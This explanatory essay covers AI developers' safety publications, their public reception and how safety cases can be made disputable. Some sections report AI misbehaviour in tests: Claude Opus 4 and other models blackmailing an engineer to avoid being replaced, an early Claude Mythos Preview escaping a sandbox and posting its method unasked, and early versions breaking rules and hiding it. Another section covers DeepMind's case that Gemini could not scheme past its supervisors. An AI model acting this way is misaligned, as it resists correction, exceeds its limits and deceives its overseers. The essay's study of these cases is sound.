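# Presenting AI safety arguments so that the public can understand and dispute them

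## What AI developers publish about safety, and what outsiders need from it

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, publish documents about the harm those models could do and the company's reasons for releasing them. They began doing so voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, two years before California became the first American state to require such a document. Developers now publish several kinds of document, so an outsider who wants to object to a developer's reasoning first has to find the one that contains it.

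### Five kinds of document

The developer writes all five. They differ in what they cover, when they appear and which decision they support.

| Document | What it covers | When it appears | Decision it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | One model | At release | Whether a buyer or programmer should use the model for a given job |
| System card | One model and the safeguards around it | At release | Whether the developer should release the model |
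| Safety framework | All of a company's frontier models | Standing policy, with occasional revisions | What the company will do when a model becomes more dangerous |
| Risk report | The company's current models taken together | Every few months | Whether to go on developing and deploying them |
| Safety case | One system in one setting | Before a major decision | Whether the system is safe enough to go ahead |

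The model card is the oldest and shortest of these documents. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a page or two describing a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups of people. One of their examples gave separate error rates by sex and age for a program that detects smiles in photographs. System cards developed from model cards and are much longer. Anthropic says its system cards contain benchmark results, known limitations, safety tests, information about training, and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers use the two names loosely, so readers can't rely on a document's title to know what it contains.

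A safety framework consists mostly of a company's promises about which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish one (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024), and twelve had done so by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them. The frameworks have different names, such as responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework, which can confuse newcomers. Anthropic has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and describes what the company believes best practice should be, while its Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, is meant to satisfy California's law and other rules. The two differ in what they cover. For example, the compliance framework includes cyberattacks,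 for which the voluntary policy sets no thresholds. Anyone checking whether Anthropic kept a promise therefore needs to know which document contains it.

Of the documents a developer publishes, the risk report comes closest to a public argument that its models are safe enough to keep running. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering the ways harm could happen, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. The company gives the report to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake who can appoint board members, and submits it to outside reviewers.

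Safety cases come from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl and colleagues define one as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* quotes a British defence standard that also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The method spread after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies could follow every design rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. A safety case therefore starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue that it is safe. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines the argument before it reaches decision-makers.

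Unlike a framework, a safety case must also argue that passing the tests makes the system safe enough. A company can show that it ran every test its framework lists without making that argument. Critics of safety cases think they give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those that existed then. Outsiders will more often find only parts of a safety case, scattered across system cards and risk reports.

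### Threat models, evaluations and thresholds

A threat model describes how harm would come about, including who acts, what they lack, and what role the AI model plays. For example, one threat model might be that a person with no laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous virus can easily find written instructions, but fails in the laboratory because the cultures die and there is nobody to ask why. In that case, the danger would be an AI model that is good at troubleshooting.

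An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Here, testers could describe failed experiments to the model and count how often its diagnosis matches a virologist's. The score means little without the threat model, because readers cannot tell whether troubleshooting was the right thing to test. A biologist might argue, for example, that obtaining the starting materials is the harder step.

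A threshold is the level at which the developer has said it will act differently. For instance: if the model diagnoses failed experiments as well as a typical virologist, the company will release it only with filters that block such questions. This threshold concerns capability. A developer can also set a limit on the risk itself, as Buhl and colleagues do in a sketch of a safety case, where risk becomes unacceptable once the system has a one in ten million chance per year, or more, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. (They offer the figure purely as an illustration.)

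Capability thresholds are easier to test against than risk thresholds, which are closer to what most people care about. Connecting the two takes an argument that developers have mostly left unfinished. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

### What openness has to achieve

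AI developers' safety publications should help readers judge whether the developers deserve trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued against aiming simply for more trust, because trusting those who don't deserve it is a mistake. People need to be able to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust everyone else, which requires evidence of whether somebody is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill doubted that transparency alone supplies such evidence. It ends secrecy, but readers can be given more material than they are able to judge, and a deceiver can publish as much as anyone. If O'Neill is right, a longer system card is not in itself a reason to trust the developer more, and a document that gives some readers good grounds to trust the developer less has served its purpose.

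The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, turned a similar idea into a test in its 2012 report *Science as an Open Enterprise*. The report's working group, which included O'Neill, asked that scientific information be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. The test applies fairly easily to AI safety documents. A system card is accessible if people who look for it can find it, including its earlier versions. It is intelligible if its intended readers can explain the claim and the reasons in their own words. A test result is assessable if readers know who paid the testers and how they chose the questions, and usable if others can do further work with it, such as rerunning the test or comparing the figure with another company's.

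But the Royal Society was writing about scientists, so it could assume that researchers would answer a published objection or have their silence count against them. Companies have no such custom, so AI safety documents also need to be contestable, meaning that outsiders can find grounds to dispute a claim and the company must answer them. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, and so makes itself vulnerable to her. A developer does something similar when it states in advance what would prove it wrong and commits to answering anyone who finds such evidence.

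Outsiders can understand a safety commitment and still be unable to dispute it, if they cannot tell whether the company has kept it. For example, a framework might say, "We will pause development, as appropriate, if risks become unacceptable." The sentence is easy to understand, but nobody could show that the company had broken it. Real frameworks are often not much firmer. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median framework scored 18% and the best, Anthropic's, 34%. The scores measure written commitments, involve some subjective judgement, and may misrepresent what a company does in practice, but the finding about wording does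 not depend on the exact scores.

Experts can sometimes dispute a safety claim that the people it affects cannot understand. Suppose a developer publishes all the code and logs from a test of whether its model can break into a computer network, and promises to answer reports of errors within a month. A security researcher reruns the test, discovers that a faulty setup stopped the model before it had properly started, and gets the result corrected. A hospital administrator, whose network such an attack might hit, could not understand any of the published material. The administrator still benefits from the researcher's work, since a few able critics can protect many other people. But nobody raises the objections that only the administrator could have made, for instance that hospitals cannot install security updates nearly as fast as the developer assumes.

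### Who the outsiders are

Different groups within the public have different reasons to dispute a safety argument. Users know how a model behaves in their own work, so they are well placed to dispute a system card's account of the model's intended uses and limitations. Affected communities, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model or people whose job applications it sorts, may never use the product themselves. They could accept every test result and still object to the developer's choice of which harms to count, or to the developer deciding for them how much risk is acceptable.

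Journalists often want to compare a company's current promises with its old ones, so they need dated versions and an explanation of each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is making a sensible revision or backing away from a commitment. Legislators are more likely to dispute whether the company should set its own thresholds at all, and which of its promises should become legal duties.

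Outsiders also include virologists, statisticians, water-system engineers and other specialists who may know nothing about how an AI model works but can spot a false premise in a threat model faster than the people who wrote it. Investors have a stake too, as do firms that build products on the models and could inherit the liability. In the summary of its safety practices, Anthropic invites feedback from "the AI community and policymakers", which leaves out most of these people.

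### What the law requires developers to publish

By October 2026, three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted laws on frontier AI transparency, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law came first, and its approach follows *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose motto was "trust but verify".

California's law SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside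 evaluators took part (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They can meet this requirement with a system card that contains the same information.

Developers must give the public a summary of the assessment but can keep the assessment itself private. They may also redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The public sees less about risks from a company's internal use of its own models. Summaries of those assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and are exempt from the state's public records law.

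The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The law does not entitle a reader worried about discrimination in hiring to an answer.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine for a developer that breaches its own framework at $1 million per violation, and note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trust but Verify* that California, as it puts the law into effect, also has to decide how detailed a framework must be. Every transparency report must include a way for people to contact the developer, but the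 publication rules don't require the developer to reply, and they include no equivalent of the public comment period on an environmental impact statement.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that align the state's RAISE Act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027. The rules on summaries and redaction match California's almost word for word. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each item. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek them, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

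Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. By contrast, SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave outside assessment optional and require developers only to disclose its use.

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it send their frameworks, and a report on each model, to the EU's AI Office. The public may see much less, because companies need to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or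 expose sensitive commercial information. The European rules cover a broader set of harms than any of the American ones, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The American duties may not last in this form. The Trump administration wants a light national law that would override state AI laws, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these efforts and compares nine state, international and industry schemes. It found that all nine have developers publish a safety framework, though often in redacted or summarised form.

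## How published model cards and system cards have been received

Before model cards, a company that bought an AI model often learned where it failed only after the failure had affected someone. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed the cards in 2019, they gave the example of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student. Commercial facial recognition systems could not detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The products' documentation had done little to reveal this. Model cards would report error rates for both single groups and combinations of groups before a buyer chose a model.

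The proposal listed seven kinds of reader, mostly people who build, choose or regulate AI models. The list also included people affected by a model, who could use the card to understand the model or "pursue remedies". Later research suggests that cards have served the professionals much better than the people affected.

### What the cards contain

In the broadest survey, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 74,970 models that developers had uploaded by October 2022 to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They found cards for 32,111 of the models, or 43%, but those models accounted for nine-tenths of all downloads. They then used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

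| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model. Sections on limitations and evaluation were uncommon, and the share of cards that included them was falling, while training and environmental sections were becoming more common. The average card had 191 words, well short of the page or two in the original proposal. When developers did report test results, they usually gave one overall score instead of the breakdown by group that model cards were mainly invented to provide. A model-building tool had automatically written 542 of the 639 environmental sections.

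Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards increase downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had almost no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, but the other batch of 26 did no better than the comparison group, possibly because Thanksgiving fell in the weeks after the change. This is weak evidence that cards attract users, and downloads don't show whether anyone understood the cards.

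Popular models now have longer cards than that average. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found a median of 451 words for the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and 483 for the most liked. Length doesn't show whether a card explains the model's limits, and other recent work suggests that many cards don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined cards for models that anyone can download and run, and found that their safety sections frequently relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the developer had tested the model or under what conditions it became unsafe.

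Developers may also publish information somewhere other than the card. *ES-Trace* (2026) compared different documents for 26 models that write computer code. All 26 cards omitted the carbon emissions field that Hugging Face provides, although some developers had discussed emissions in their technical papers. A member of the public who took the card for the full record would conclude that those developers had never looked into emissions.

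Comparing companies is harder still, because they don't use the same headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) covers the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 Hugging Face model cards. It counts 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. More than 90% of the 100 cards described the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Liang and colleagues found much lower shares, but the samples and methods differ too much for the gap to show progress.

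### Two scores for the same company

Mamirov and colleagues also built a program that graded the public documentation of 50 models. It searched the web for each topic on a checklist, and three language models voted on whether the developer had covered the topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80%, and most other companies scored below 60%.

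That is surprising for xAI, which tied for last place that same month in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), with 14 points out of 100. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton produce the index yearly, and its third edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. I think most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two projects count.

The *AI Transparency Atlas* gives 45% of its marks for safety tests and severe risks, so a company can score well by publishing a decent card on those subjects. The index also covers training data, computing power, model size and product use, and xAI disclosed very little about these. The three language models' grading may also have been generous. Readers who saw only one of the two scores would badly misjudge how open xAI is.

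The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though the project's website gives 41. The drop is partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that scored 32 or less. Without those four, the average would be close to 50. But some companies did become much less open, or at least failed to keep up with the stricter standard. Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% a year earlier to 30%.

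### Whether readers understand a card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) observed people reading a model card, whereas the studies above measure what developers wrote. They began with ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, who read a standard card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand the card or know what to do with it. Some had trouble with the content themselves. One asked what the card meant by calling its training data "fairly neutral".

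The team then built an interactive card with plainer wording, a short summary at the top and the technical detail collapsed below. Readers could enter their own sentences, see the model's output and record that they disagreed with it. Of 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree in the field, 18 found this version easier to read and understand.

The result is encouraging, but everyone saw the standard card first, and the researchers were asking for opinions about their own design. They did not test whether people could correctly explain the model's limits afterwards. The participants also worked with data for a living, so a patient or a job applicant would probably have found the standard card harder. Three of the analysts stressed the importance of being able to contest the model's results, which a printed page doesn't allow.

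### From six pages to 244

The documents that accompany frontier models have become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages.

Some of the extra length is evidence that outsiders would not otherwise see. Anthropic describes incidents in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and tried to hide it, and admits that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first used them inside the company. Other parts matter less to someone worried about safety, such as a section of striking or amusing outputs that staff collected and an appendix of tests that Anthropic considers less relevant to a model with so few users.

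Those users were few because Anthropic had decided against a general release. It gave Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it to find and fix weaknesses in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). Six days later, the security blog flyingpenguin published a scathing response, *The Boy That Cried Mythos*. Its best-known complaint is that the card devotes just seven of its 244 pages to the claim that the model is too dangerous to release.

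The count is right for the cybersecurity section, which runs from page 47 to page 53. But Anthropic also explains its decision on pages 13 and 14. It says the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and that attackers would benefit if everyone had access. It refers readers to a separate technical post for details. Somebody who turned straight to the seven pages of test evidence in the cybersecurity section would miss this short explanation.

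A footnote on page 13 adds that the decision to hold back the model was not based on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that sets no thresholds for cyberattacks. No one could have predicted the decision by reading the policy.

flyingpenguin had better objections than the page count. Anthropic's announcement spoke of thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and the card's cybersecurity section contains no such number, so the most widely repeated claim was missing from the most detailed document. The blog also took apart a test in which the model tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts. Almost all the successes used the same two bugs, however, and once the testers removed those, the rate fell to 4.4%. The blog found both figures in the card. Anthropic had published the result that most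 weakened its own headline number, and it took a hostile reader less than a week to use it.

The blog was wrong, however, to conclude that the danger was all marketing. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own trials for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and found the model a step up from earlier frontier models. By August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) was reporting that Project Glasswing had found 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

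### The blackmail test

Far more people learned about the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 from headlines than from reading it. In one test, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic also reported that when the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

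TechCrunch's headline was that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained further down that the company was fictional, and the BBC also mentioned that the model had only two choices. The reporters understood the test, but people who saw only the headlines could easily think an AI model had blackmailed somebody at Anthropic.

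The finding was still worth reporting. Anthropic wanted to know what the model would do when it had few options, and it resorted to blackmail more often than earlier models had. A developer can't control press coverage, but it can make the key sentence hard to misquote by stating the conditions and the number together, as in "In an invented scenario that left the model two choices, it tried blackmail in 84% of runs."

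Later retellings also tend to leave out the conditions of a test. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a locked-down computer and message the researcher. The model did both, but Anthropic was worried because it then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Four months later, The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had withheld a model "when its most capable system escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher". That account omits the instruction and the unrequested posting. It also suggests that Anthropic held the model back because of the escape, whereas Anthropic's stated reason was what attackers could do with it.

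### The August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. The company argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, but it raised one rating, for harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Axios and most of the other coverage led with that change, though this was the outlet's impression rather than a count. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), which appeared the same day, led with an unreleased model and then reported the new rating.

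The Next Web thought the most serious item was in the report's fourth section. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to provide training feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without screening that could stop someone who wanted to build a known type of weapon. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

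Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had typed during those months, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from testers who were trying to provoke bad answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that it has other undiscovered failures of this kind.

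For anyone who wants to dispute Anthropic's claims, The Next Web's story about the filter gap was more useful than SiliconANGLE's about the risk rating. The rating is a judgement, and Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, while writing that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The filter gap is a fact about a safeguard Anthropic had been relying on. Its first risk report, in February, overlooked the contractor platforms altogether, and Anthropic has since corrected that assessment from "very low" to "low". One can reasonably reply that the gap is closed and apparently did no harm, while the risk from misaligned models may grow. Even so, SiliconANGLE's article did not mention the gap.

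The rating probably got more coverage than the gap because it was easier to report. A reporter with a few hours can find a changed word by comparing two summaries, and readers can follow it without technical knowledge, whereas the gap takes several paragraphs to explain. Working quickly may also have led to mistakes. SiliconANGLE said the category with the new rating covered "smaller hazards", although in April Anthropic had defined much the same threat as actions that substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe.

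### Whether the press punishes candour

Anthropic received all this coverage because it published its results. A developer that never ran the blackmail test, or kept the result private, would have had no blackmail headlines. Some developers conclude that candour puts them at a disadvantage, and they are partly right. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for the cards of 14 widely used image and video generators and checked whether they discussed child sexual abuse material. Only OpenAI's cards for its Sora models had sections on the subject. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card at all. These companies may have good safeguards, but a journalist who wants to criticise a company's child-safety testing will find much more to quote from OpenAI.

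Disclosing little can also hurt a company's reputation, though less than disclosing alarming behavior does. Midjourney and xAI, which makes Grok Imagine, tied for last place in the transparency index with a score of 14, but a low score is much less newsworthy than a model that blackmails.

Companies differ too much in how much they publish for bad headlines to be the deciding factor. IBM, for example, scored 95 on the same index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how highly each company values it, and that industry-wide incentives for or against it explain much less. Companies that sell to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest, so some customers may be rewarding disclosure. Anthropic's behaviour fits this pattern. Its cards kept growing after the blackmail coverage, and it later disclosed the filter gap, partly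 so that other developers would check for the same fault. However, its openness is selective. In 2025 it left the index's researchers to compile its entry.

The best answer to the objection is to run the same test on every developer's models. A month after the blackmail headlines, Anthropic researchers published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. The behaviour was common across the industry, and Anthropic had been blamed because it reported it first. The new state laws reduce the advantage of silence by requiring every large developer to publish something, but they cover only catastrophic risks as the laws define them, so a company can still withhold the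 results of most other tests.

### Commentators who read for everyone else

Hardly anyone reads a 244-page card. Workroom Productions told its software testers that they could not realistically hope to understand a card in a few minutes, so they should skim one for ten minutes, pick out something interesting and swap findings. The public relies on a similar division of labour, in which a few specialists read the documents and explain them to everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the Mythos Preview card for his newsletter readers in *Claude Mythos* (2026), and *How scary is Claude Mythos?* offered "303 pages in 21 minutes".

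Many people were further from the evidence than that. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman broke off from writing about a war with Iran to warn about Mythos, and Newport answered his column in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Newport's readers were reading a reply to a column about a company's announcement, and most of the test results were in a document separate from that announcement.

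These intermediaries can spot what a hurried reporter misses, as flyingpenguin did with the two Firefox bugs, but they can also exaggerate. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* said that Anthropic had built an AI that could break into "almost any computer on Earth". The outside testers quoted in the card were more careful, judging the model capable of attacking at least small company networks with weak defences. They warned that it might do better with a larger computing budget, but it had failed in a simulation of industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test computer.

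When Mythos Preview launched, one commentator presented it as a threat to nearly every computer, while another dismissed it as marketing. Readers without technical training can't settle that disagreement by deciding who sounds more expert. It helps them a great deal when a commentator gives page numbers. The blog flyingpenguin did, so anyone with the card can quickly confirm that the cybersecurity section has seven pages, and can also find the explanation on pages 13 and 14 that the blog left out of its count.

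## Stating a safety claim that can be disputed

When a developer puts its conclusion on one page and the evidence for it thirty pages later, even a critic who quotes page numbers can miss the argument, as flyingpenguin did with the Mythos Preview card. Safety engineers try to prevent this with a method called claims, arguments and evidence, in which they state each claim with its evidence and the reason the evidence supports it.

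### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The author begins with the top-level claim, which is the single statement the safety case sets out to establish, and divides it into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with something like a test result. Take the earlier example of a person with no laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous virus. A developer might write:

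- Top-level claim: the model gives such a person no significant help in growing the virus.
- First sub-claim: these people fail because they cannot work out why their cultures die.
- Second sub-claim: the model cannot work it out either.
- Evidence for the second sub-claim: given 100 descriptions of failed experiments, the model agreed with a virologist's diagnosis in only 12.

In this method, an "argument" is the reason that one line supports another. The two sub-claims support the top-level claim only if dying cultures are the only obstacle, or at least the only one the model could help with. The score of 12 out of 100 supports the second sub-claim only if the descriptions resemble what a beginner would type and 12 correct answers are too few to be useful. The developer has to write these reasons down too, because they are often the easiest part to dispute.

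Authors tend to leave out their reasons for thinking the evidence supports a safety claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a template by AI Security Institute researchers in which the claim that a system poses "no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A reader who doubts the claim can see the evidence but has to guess why the researchers thought it was enough.

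A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. In the virus example, a critic could attack the second sub-claim by showing the model diagnosing a batch of real failures. Engineers call this a rebutting defeater. The critic could also point out that the testers never showed the model photographs of the cultures. This would be an undercutting defeater, which removes a reason for thinking the model is safe without giving a reason to think it is dangerous.

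Developers should list the defeaters (reasons to doubt the claim) they know of and respond to each. They can answer a defeater with new evidence or narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. If they can do neither, they should admit that the doubt remains and explain why they are going ahead anyway.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did not try to show that the model shared its developers' goals, which is much harder. They argued instead that it was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue goals its developers never intended while hiding the fact. The argument had two main steps:

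1. To cause severe harm inside the company, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, so that it could get past the people and programs supervising it. The other is basic situational awareness, or knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Suppose someone argues that a burglar can't get into a house because the burglar needs both a key and an alarm code, and has only one of them. If both steps are true, the conclusion follows. But a neighbour who has seen an open window would dispute the first step, because the burglar may not need either.

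DeepMind supported the first step mainly by comparing the model to an employee. Ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging companies, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill to succeed. The second step relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what a team of six outsiders found when they reviewed the case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. They praise the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and most of their objections depend on that explicitness. The team found its review method useful, which is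 unsurprising because Bloomfield helped develop it, but readers can judge the objections on their own merits.

### What the top-level claim has to fix

In its diagram of the argument, DeepMind claimed that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model's goals were misaligned. The reviewers could not tell what several of these words covered.

| What a reader needs to know | What DeepMind wrote | What remained unclear |
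| --- | --- | --- |
| Which system? | "AI model X" | Whether X was the model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Who uses it? | Staff, under "internal deployment" | Whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| What harm, and how much? | "Severe harm" | How many deaths or how much money |
| For how long? | The near future, including immediate successors within four months | What change would end the claim sooner |

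The reviewers also could not tell whether the case influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card cites it, but DeepMind's safety framework describes this line of work as exploratory. Readers need to know because a flaw in the case would matter much more if it helped justify the release than if it were only research.

DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined because, as it wrote in another paper, it thinks society and not the company should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees on a definition, the developer has to state what scale of harm it means. I think they are right, because a company that gives a figure gives people something to reject without deciding for them what society will tolerate. To continue their review, they defined severe harm themselves as an incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths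 or thousands of casualties.

With that definition and some invented details, DeepMind's claim could become:

> Google DeepMind's staff use Gemini 2.5 Pro as a coding assistant, with the tools and supervision described in section 2. In this use, the model will not secretly work against its developers in a way that causes an incident that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion. This claim expires on 30 September 2025, or earlier if we give the model new tools.

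Outsiders could now dispute the claim in several ways. A Google engineer outside DeepMind might report that other teams use the model too. A security researcher could argue that the listed tools let the model change software on billions of phones, and a journalist could notice in October that the claim had lapsed and nobody had replaced it. Four months without a disaster would not prove the claim true, because disasters on this scale are rare anyway. People can usefully dispute its conditions and the reasoning behind it.

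Narrowing a claim also makes it less informative. The rewritten version doesn't cover whether the model is safe for the rest of Google to use, or what happens if someone gives it a badly chosen instruction. A developer could narrow its claim until it was easy to defend but of no interest to anyone, so it should list the main omissions next to the claim.

Anthropic publicly narrowed some of the claims in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A changelog dated three days after the document limits some statements about risk to failures like those found in that model. Readers could have taken the original wording to cover all future alignment risks. Another entry clarifies that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. Anthropic also added page numbers, which make it easier for critics to quote the document.

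Developers can also state in advance which later models an argument covers. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4, set conditions a later model had to meet to be covered. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

### Diagrams and prose

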